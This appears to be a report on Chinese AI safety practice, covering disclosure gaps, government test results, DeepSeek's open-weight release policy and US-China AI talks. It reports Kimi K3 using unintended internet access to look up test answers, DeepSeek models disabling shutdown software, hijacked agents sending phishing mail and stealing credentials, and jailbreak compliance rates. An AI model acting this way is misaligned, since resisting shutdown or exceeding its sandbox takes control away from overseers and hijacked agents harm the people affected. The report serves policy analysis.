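| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F |
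| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

The three Chinese companies did best on current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba beat Meta. All three failed risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities. This is roughly what one would expect, since their regulators test them on content. Elon Musk's xAI and the European company Mistral also got failing grades, and the institute concluded that inadequate safety was a global problem.

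Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the survey. Reviewers found it more open than its Chinese peers and said it had prepared for incidents in some useful ways. They also praised Alibaba for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. None of the three had published a safety framework, not even Z.ai, which had promised one at Seoul. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), an earlier edition, had found promising signs among the companies ranked below the top three. Since then, Z.ai's grade has fallen from D to D- and DeepSeek's from D to F.

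In that winter edition the reviewers also gave Chinese law some credit. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* quotes their view that binding rules on content labels and incident reports, together with voluntary national standards, gave Chinese firms "stronger baseline accountability" on some indicators than Western ones. By summer they were less generous, writing that the three Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected the rules around them rather than any leadership of their own, and that leaving existential safety entirely to the government amounted to "complete passivity". The two judgments are compatible because the law makes Chinese companies label content and report incidents, which many Western companies need not do, but gives them little reason to run tests that no regulator asks for.

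The index mostly measures what companies disclose. A company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing will get a bad grade, and a few indicators reward companies for signing statements or answering the institute's own survey. The gap between the leaders and the rest may also be smaller in practice than the gap in their grades. Reviewers complained that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came near a red line.

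### Safety results for 31 of 857 models

In October 2026 the American research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. SemiAnalysis found results that it could match to a specific model for 31 of the 857, or 3.6 percent, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine models had such a result by the day they launched. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

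A result counted only if it was a figure or a substantive finding on harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards), privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that the company had tested the model did not count. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) adds that the total included 116 research models and that the researchers did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions.

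These choices push the percentage down. A company that tested its best model carefully, published all the results and then released thirty smaller versions without separate results would score about 3 percent. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their percentages, because the companies name and count versions differently. It also gave no figure for American developers, who might also score low if someone counted every small model they released. Companies may also have run tests without publishing the results.

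It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, a finding that does not depend on how one counts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or similar documents for some of their major models.

Chinese AI companies sometimes release models without publishing safety test results. When Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026, for example, it reported strong coding results but none for hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to attackers who try to take over an agent. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran such tests. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that involved exploiting software flaws with no stated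 malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models but less often than other Chinese ones, and it was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models. Some of these results were favorable, so a wish to hide bad news does not fully explain why Z.ai reported none. Such safeguards also matter less than usual in an open-weight model.

### Kimi K3 and the open door

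Eric Xu of Huawei has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that American companies debate. If it isn't, the shortage of published tests would be less worrying.

An incident in August 2026 suggests that at least a mild form of the risk has arrived. The American start-up Frontier Security gave Moonshot's model Kimi K3 cybersecurity exercises in what it believed was a closed environment. The model found that it could reach the internet and looked up the solutions on a public website instead of working them out, according to *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026). Moonshot did not immediately comment, according to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*.

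Frontier Security ran the test itself, using free software from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute). Several news reports misleadingly said that the model had escaped from a British government test environment. The institute called the company's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and pointed out that users must configure the software themselves. Frontier Security replied that it had not meant to allow internet access.

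Kimi K3 used an opening left in its test environment and attacked no one, which is far less serious than what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July. In both cases, though, the models pursued a test by means that the testers had not intended. Frontier Security's chief executive inferred that Kimi K3 lacks the internal guardrails of other models, but one badly sealed test is weak evidence for that. Better evidence on Chinese models came in October, when the Beijing group Fangcun AI found that a new DeepSeek model sometimes disabled software meant to shut it down, as reported in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*.

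### How far behind Chinese models are

Xu's doubt is partly about capability, which government testers have measured. They usually estimate how many months a Chinese model trails by comparing its release date with that of an American model that performed about as well. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It then found GLM-5.2, released in June, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a gap of six months. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched a model that Anthropic had released four months earlier. UK AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

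Others think the gap has almost closed. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which holds that Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage in quality, and the former White House adviser David Sacks, who puts the American lead at six to nine months. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 92.9. On a private test, in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, the scores were 41.7 and 80.1. Nearly every strong model now does well on the public questions, and some may have seen them in training. The estimates for hacking may also understate the gap, because Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, notes that UK AISI found a larger one outside its narrow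 cyber tasks.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test published in July, gives the most detailed figures. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. In a separate test on 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, full control over what the attacked program runs, while the best models did so on about 20.

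Xu therefore has a point about the most dangerous hacking skills, which Kimi K3 did not have in July. But an open model can do serious damage while it is still well behind the best closed ones. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack. Kimi K3's weights were due for release within days, and Moonshot could not take them back afterwards.

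The lag is also short compared with the time it takes to build a testing programme. If Chinese models stay four to eight months behind, they would match the American models of July 2026 between November 2026 and March 2027. Matching the agents that attacked Hugging Face could take longer, since those were experimental and may have been more capable than any model on sale. On these figures, Chinese developers will experience the risks soon even without the speed-up that Xu suggested, and speeding up would leave them less time to prepare.

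Chip shortages may slow Chinese AI companies down and make safety work harder. According to the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), one effect of the shortage is that Chinese laboratories have to spend engineering time adapting their models to domestic chips. That leaves those engineers less time to test for dangerous capabilities.

### Limits on hacking ability

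In October 2026, Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company said it had removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and trial-and-error training exercises, but had kept general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and attacking software flaws, the model scored 81.0 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures. No outsider has checked these figures, which The Indian Express reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

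Even by Moonshot's account, the weakened model is better at hacking than its predecessor. The company said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed American models, a company that trails them by months could publish almost anything it can build and still keep this promise. The promise would be stronger if Moonshot compared each model with the best open-weight model, which criminals can already use.

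Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that other companies took similar steps. Tencent cut cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Alibaba launched the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would become strong enough to cause real harm.

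The companies also had a legal motive. In October the commerce ministry proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, and "world-leading" language models might face limits on use abroad. Moonshot made its announcement a week later. A company that wanted to keep foreign users had good reason to remove these attack capabilities before the rules took effect. Alibaba's decision may have been purely commercial, which makes it the hardest to interpret. Z.ai acted before the ministry published its draft, so the draft alone cannot explain Z.ai's reviews, but the company gave up less by reviewing its models than it would have by withholding or weakening one.

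Still, the draft was open for comment when Moonshot acted, and the company gave up performance it could have advertised. This is better evidence of concern than any signature on the 2024 commitments. Such measures are also needed. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Xiaojian Li, the founder of Fangcun AI, considers removing hacking material from training a good compromise between cost and effect, but says no method eliminates the risk.

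All these cuts concern hacking. None of the companies has reported similar limits on biological knowledge or held back a model because it might escape control. DeepSeek has since named both among the risks that could stop it from publishing a model's weights.

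## DeepSeek: conditions for releasing its strongest models

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 for anyone to download, alter and build into products. R1 competed with OpenAI's o1 on a range of benchmarks, according to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025). Critics objected that DeepSeek had documented no tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or hacking. A month earlier, the company had joined sixteen other Chinese developers in promising to look for severe threats in their models. It had also announced another model, V3, on 26 December 2024. *DeepSeek-V3*, an entry in the AI Agent Index compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists "Unknown" under safety policies.

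DeepSeek may have run such tests privately, as one anonymous source has claimed. Other researchers soon tested R1. Capacity's *DeepSeek* reports that R1 blocked none of the harmful prompts tried by a team from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania. The security company Enkrypt AI found R1 11 times more likely than o1 to produce harmful output. Both tests measured R1's willingness to answer. They give little evidence of whether its answers would have helped a competent attacker, which matters more for a model that anyone with some skill can retrain to stop refusing.

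DeepSeek has since published some information about safety. In *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, it explains to users how its models work, partly to reduce the risks of improper use. It also published a first safety evaluation in *Nature*. According to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *DeepSeek Warns of Jailbreak Risks in Open-Source AI Models*, the company found that open models, including its own R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, were particularly vulnerable to jailbreaks. This finding is more credible because it reflects badly on DeepSeek's own work.

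### What US government testers found

In September 2025, CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek. It compared R1, the later version R1-0528, and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks, according to 聯合新聞網's *美國政府發布報告 指DeepSeek存在多重缺陷與風險*. One of the American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, also has open weights. The best American model solved over 20 percent more software and hacking tasks than V3.1.

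DeepSeek did much worse on safeguards. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. The testers also tried to hijack agents with instructions that would divert them from the user's task. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to obey as those running on frontier American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole login details.

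CAISI is not a neutral party. It called the Chinese models "adversary AI" in its report and also measured how often they repeated the Chinese government's narratives, a separate concern from hijacking. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and short-sighted. Still, researchers outside government had found similar weaknesses in R1, and DeepSeek's own *Nature* paper is consistent with their findings, so political bias is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 94 to 8.

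In April 2026, CAISI tested a preview of DeepSeek's next flagship, V4 Pro, this time for ability and cost but not for safeguards. These are some of its scores:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private test) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Graduate-level science questions (public test) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
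| Overall rating | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

CAISI calculated the overall rating by estimating each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, as if the models were students and the tasks were exam questions. A lead of 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points over V4 Pro multiplies the odds by about twelve. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

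On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which had fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, rated the model level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The choice of benchmarks can therefore change a model's estimated lag by half a year, and DeepSeek's later safety policy depends on this kind of comparison.

V4 Pro's built-in safeguards also held up badly under adversarial testing in May, according to Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*.

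### The policy of 3 December 2026

DeepSeek had no published safety framework when it received a failing grade in the summer 2026 AI Safety Index. On 3 December it posted a 12-page summary of a framework in its website's transparency centre. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, the company writes that a growing body of research suggests frontier models may already have the potential to cause harm on a systemic scale. This is a considerable change from 2025, when it published strong models without mentioning such risks in any safety policy.

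The fullest account of the policy is by a Chinese technology journalist, 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. DeepSeek names four risk areas:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological risks
- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of control

In each area, evaluators ask in order what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a given channel can reduce the resulting risk to an acceptable level. A channel is either published weights or a service that DeepSeek runs itself, through its website or an interface for other companies' software. The answer to the last question can differ between channels. For example, if a model can write working attack code, DeepSeek may be able to filter requests for it on its own website, but those filters do not apply to downloaded copies.

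Evaluators then place the model in one of three levels by comparing it with other companies' models:

| Level | Ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without DeepSeek's filters, approval by the ethics committee, and possibly release in stages |
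| L3 | At or above the frontier | Red-line analysis must show a margin of safety, which DeepSeek records internally; otherwise no publication |

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that a model gets a separate level for each area, so it could be L1 in biology and L3 in hacking. One high level is enough to trigger the strict conditions, because nobody can publish only the harmless part of a set of weights. Separate levels are better than a single overall ranking, in which a weak score in mathematics could hide a strong one in hacking.

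For L2 models, DeepSeek says it will prefer safeguards that still work after release, which favours removing dangerous material from the training data over adding filters to a website. It also tests these models with its online service's filters switched off, because that is how other people will run them. TechNode and Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) describe this test as a rule for every model whose weights DeepSeek may publish, whereas 程 lists it under L2. Switching off the filters is a fairly mild test. A determined attacker would also retrain the model until it no longer refused harmful requests, and a model that behaves well without filters might behave quite differently after retraining.

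An ethics committee supervises the policy and must explicitly approve L2 releases. Its members, of whom there are at least seven, all come from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and some presumably have launch dates to meet. DeepSeek also sets the red lines. They rest mainly on expert judgement and an international discussion that is still at an early stage, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026). An outsider would have trouble proving that a model was not safely below a red line, since DeepSeek also keeps the record of the safety margin.

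### What happens when the remaining risk is too high

For each possible harm, evaluators record its severity and likelihood, how uncertain they are and why, and how much the model adds to the danger, alone and together with other models. If the company judges the risk remaining after safeguards unacceptable, it will not go ahead with that release.

DeepSeek can then delay the model, substitute another version or restrict some of its abilities, according to the Russian edition of Inc. It can also keep the weights private and still sell online access if that channel passes its own assessment. According to Exame, approval for online access does not authorise publication of the weights. DeepSeek expects most decisions to be about the channel and conditions of a release, and few about whether to release at all.

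DeepSeek became popular partly because businesses could run its models on their own computers. If it keeps its best model private, those customers may switch to a rival's open model or start paying for DeepSeek's online service. Because withholding the weights could increase revenue, delaying both the open release and the online service would be clearer evidence of concern about safety. By 4 December DeepSeek had not withheld any model under the policy, and it said it remained committed to open weights.

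Some of its other promises will be easier to check. DeepSeek says it will publish a model card, a short document describing the model, with every general-purpose release, so anyone can see on launch day whether it has done so. The card should name the risk areas covered, summarise the test results (including any from outside evaluators) and explain why DeepSeek decided to release the model.

The company also promises that its licences and terms of use will cover the listed harms. DeepSeek released V4-Pro-0813, the official version of V4 Pro, in August under the MIT licence (NVIDIA, 2026). That licence lets people use and modify a model for almost anything, so DeepSeek will have to change its licence or put the restrictions in separate terms. Neither change would stop a criminal who has already downloaded the weights.

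### A worked example

The levels depend on what other companies have released, so a model's level can change while the model stays the same. Suppose DeepSeek measures hacking ability on a scale from 0 to 100 (all scores here are invented). The best open-weight model scores 60, and the frontier is at 80. DeepSeek has three new models, which score 55, 70 and 85. Then a rival publishes the weights of a model that scores 75.

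| DeepSeek's model | Level before the rival's release | Level afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Scores 55 | L1 | L1 |
| Scores 70 | L2 | L1 |
| Scores 85 | L3 | L3 |

The model at 70 was above the best open-weight model and is now below it. As 程 describes the rules, it no longer needs a red-line analysis or the committee's approval, although its hacking ability has not changed. Similarly, if an American company raised the frontier from 80 to 90, the model at 85 would fall from L3 to L2.

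A reasonable argument for this design is that criminals who can already download a model that scores 75 gain little from one that scores 70. If DeepSeek held its model back, it would lose users and make hardly anyone safer.

However, the argument is weaker than it looks, because a second model gives attackers a backup and may be cheaper to run or better at attacks that the first handles badly. The rule also lets the least careful company set the standard for every developer that follows the rule. If several developers adopted similar policies, each could truthfully say that its latest model added little to what was already available, while the models as a group became steadily more dangerous. DeepSeek might even loosen its own limit if its earlier releases count towards the open-weight reference.

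The reference can change quickly. CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out on 16 June 2026. A month later Moonshot presented Kimi K3, which within a day had beaten Anthropic's most advanced model on a widely watched coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China. Neither overall ability nor a coding leaderboard measures hacking ability, so these releases may not have changed every one of DeepSeek's references. But if a model takes several months to test, the reference could easily change before testing ends.

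DeepSeek's policy contains two partial protections against such a slide. Its evaluators must record how much a model adds to the cumulative risk, and it must not release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. If DeepSeek applies both rules to L1 models, it could refuse to publish the model at 70 even after the rival's release. But the reported rule for L1 allows publication, and 程 mentions red-line analysis only for L2 and L3. 程 also gives no score above which DeepSeek must keep a model's weights private whatever its rivals have done. The protection therefore seems to depend on the company's judgement in each case. A fixed limit would be stronger, as would a rule that a model keeps the level it had when testing began.

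L3 has drawn the most press attention, but it may rarely apply. On CAISI's hacking challenges, V4 Pro scored less than half as much as GPT-5.5. As long as DeepSeek trails the American companies by several months, its new models will mostly fall into L1 or L2 for hacking, even if they are much more dangerous than today's. L3 would be easier to reach if the company counted older or weaker models as the frontier.

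### Concordia AI's evaluation

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate V4-Pro-0813, and Concordia published the results on 25 November, a week before DeepSeek published the policy. Concordia told the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek paid for the work but agreed not to review, change or block the findings, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*.

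Concordia covered five risk areas, including the four in DeepSeek's policy. It found that the model had only a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its creators, although the model resisted being shut down in some tests. The August version was substantially safer than the April preview. Concordia warned that attackers with enough technical skill could get around these improvements, because they can download and modify the model.

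The finding on shutdown is the most interesting because neither DeepSeek nor a partner hoping for more work from it had an obvious reason to invent it. Fangcun AI, which took no money from DeepSeek, had also found in October that a different DeepSeek model sometimes disabled software meant to shut it down. Two groups have now seen this behaviour in two of the company's models, so it is less likely to be an accident of one test. Resistance in a staged test does not show that a model would resist in ordinary use, or that it could succeed against people determined to stop it.

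The reassuring findings are harder to judge. DeepSeek gave up its veto, a real safeguard that many companies don't offer. But Concordia has a formal cooperation agreement with DeepSeek, according to Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI*, and similar ones with the Chinese companies MiniMax and Huawei. A group that depends on such partnerships may hesitate to fail a partner's model.

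The evaluation also came too late to affect the release. DeepSeek launched V4-Pro-0813 on 13 August, advertising much better agent abilities, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026), and the weights went online the same day. Concordia's report appeared more than three months later. The December policy requires DeepSeek to finish its own evaluation before a release, but the company has not promised an outside evaluation of every model.

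### Safety warnings or European law

DeepSeek's four risk areas closely resemble those in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts led the drafting of the code's safety chapter for the European Commission, and the text is available through the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signing the code is voluntary but helps a company show that it complies with the EU's binding AI Act. The safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", a term DeepSeek also uses. Developers who sign it promise to adopt a written safety framework, assess and reduce risks, secure their models and report incidents.

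DeepSeek's choice of risks suggests that it had the European code in mind. It includes harmful manipulation but leaves out automated AI research, which is a common concern in Western companies' own frameworks, unless DeepSeek counts this under loss of control. DeepSeek also promises to explain on its model cards how it handled personal information in the training data, which relates much more to European privacy law than to catastrophic risk.

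DeepSeek has good reason to take European regulators seriously. In 2025, according to Capacity's *DeepSeek six months on* (2025), Italy's data protection agency banned its app and Germany's asked Apple and Google to remove it from their stores. These disputes were about privacy, not dangerous capabilities. But in early 2025 LatticeFlow AI, which helped develop a tool for checking compliance with the AI Act, concluded that R1 would probably fail on cybersecurity, bias and robustness. LatticeFlow based this on smaller models derived from R1, so its evidence about R1 itself was weaker than its conclusion implied.

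It is uncertain whether the AI Act's strictest duties apply to DeepSeek. They target models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and DeepSeek has not disclosed the figure for V4, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. A company that expected to cross the threshold soon would still want a policy ready. DeepSeek's commitments also do not fully match those duties. The company says it will follow public reports about its models and accept feedback after a release, but 程 mentions no promise to report serious incidents to a regulator.

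The resemblance need not mean that DeepSeek wanted to please Brussels. Concordia had already helped to write the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework, whose tests also covered persuasion, and DeepSeek may simply have adopted the list its advisers were using. It also had domestic reasons for the policy. Actualno calls the policy a direct consequence of changing attitudes in China, where the September framework had just included a warning about models that resist shutdown. The draft export ban on AI hacking tools, published in October, gave every Chinese developer of open models a reason to show that it could tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

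DeepSeek's rules for open weights are the best sign that the safety warnings themselves had some effect. The company plans to test models in the form attackers would get them, and it has publicly accepted that it might not release its strongest ones. It also paid for an evaluation of whether V4 Pro could escape human control, and allowed the unflattering findings to be published. DeepSeek could probably have done less if it were interested only in paperwork.

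European law probably shaped the policy's vocabulary, and the warnings probably gave DeepSeek a reason to put conditions on open weights. The evidence for the European influence is circumstantial, since a shared list of risks doesn't show why a company adopted it. We will learn more from DeepSeek's next strong model, particularly if it reaches L2 in hacking and a rival publishes a better model while the committee is still deciding.

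## The United States and China: talks on AI risk

A company such as DeepSeek can decide which models it publishes, but governments will have to deal with the consequences if one of those models attacks computers abroad. The United States and China, home to most frontier AI developers, first held official talks on AI in 2024. Since then, they have affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons and agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. These agreements do not require either country to slow AI development or hold back a model.

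### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after the United States had said it would not negotiate over its technology policies. The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting and no joint statement. According to these accounts, American officials raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and Chinese officials protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides did not meet for a second session before Biden left office.

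Biden and Xi achieved more when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and said that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments included the nuclear commitment in their published accounts of the meeting.

The commitment covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon but not the software that detects an incoming missile or recommends a response, although a leader with only minutes to decide might depend heavily on that software. The two governments also offered no way to check each other's systems. Neither was known to want a machine that could launch nuclear weapons by itself, so the promise probably required little change to their plans.

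### From Beijing to Washington in 2026

President Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Analysts were discussing possible AI safety talks around the time of the Beijing summit, but the new dialogue began in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the dialogue's first session took place during the two countries' eighth round of trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who already led the trade talks, also took charge of the AI dialogue.

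Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. He also wanted the two countries to agree on how to handle agents that escape control and non-state groups that misuse AI, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. He blamed OpenAI's management for the July attack on Hugging Face. He left the pace of development to AI companies, which he said could slow down whenever they liked.

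Before the Washington summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed. Xi said at the White House that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, which relies on the Russian state broadcaster RT, reports that Trump later said he and Xi had spent little time on AI and mostly discussed his new name for it.

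### One agreement, two names

The White House fact sheet on the summit's results said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes the American text. The Chinese version comes from *Urgent* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, and from the commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

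| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | Dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November, or before the end of the month |
| Incident channel | Bilateral, for "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |
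| What counts as an incident | No definition | No definition |

The commitments are almost identical, but Chinese officials kept using the term "artificial intelligence". Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" three days after the summit. Beijing had used the same name for the Geneva talks of 2024. Either Xi had not agreed to the new term, or his officials saw no need to use it.

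The quarrel over names matters mainly because the two governments have not defined an incident, so the names could lead them to expect different things. An "AI-related incident" could be a crash involving a driverless car, whereas "SI incident" suggests something only a very advanced system could cause. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

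The two countries disagree more seriously about where such talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Guo wanted the United Nations to have the central role. At a briefing on 28 September, a reporter pointed out that China had long favoured broad multilateral rules and that a bilateral alert mechanism looked more like the American approach, and asked whether China had changed its position. Guo repeated his position on the UN and did not say whether the bilateral mechanism was enough, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). China seems to have accepted the American format without giving up its demand for broader multilateral rules.

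The two governments also agreed in Washington to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Such communications could matter if an army's AI software causes a confrontation that neither side intended.

### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, Global Times (2026) reports, citing Xinhua. He did not specify which systems or decisions humans should control. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), China's foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation on superintelligence, but the ministry did not describe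 any agreed safety mechanism.

At the APEC summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He called it "almost completely good", with some bad elements that people had to watch. Afterwards he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he spoke of "joint guardrails" on 20 November. These positions are compatible if Trump rejects worldwide rules but would accept a few that he and Xi agree on between themselves, though he has not named any.

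The most specific claim came from Bessent, in a television interview on 20 November. He reported an agreement on military AI in three different wordings, all of which appear in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026):

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that SI makes.
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
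- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These are three different promises. Under the broadest version, a drone could not choose and attack a single vehicle without human involvement. Under the narrowest, a general could approve an offensive and then let thousands of drones choose their own targets. "Involved" could mean that a person approves every strike or only that someone is watching a screen.

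China has not publicly confirmed any of the three. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find the agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with what Bessent said, but it does not mention the armed forces. The leaders could have put such a commitment in writing, since Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration in Shenzhen that promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Bessent's account may be accurate, but the agreement still rests on the word of one participant, so it is much less firmly established than the nuclear commitment made in Lima.

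Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained by late November how the arrangement would work. Both have reasons to keep it loose. In September the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. Liao also said researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, which makes it harder to choose which decisions humans must keep.

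### Whether the dialogue met and the channel works

Bessent had said in a speech in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the next session to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging testing methods would go further than any known result of the Geneva talks, because each side's engineers could use the methods at home even if the governments agreed on nothing else.

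The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported around 21 November that both sides had confirmed the session for 27 November. As of early December, it is unclear whether they met that day, and neither government is known to have published any results.

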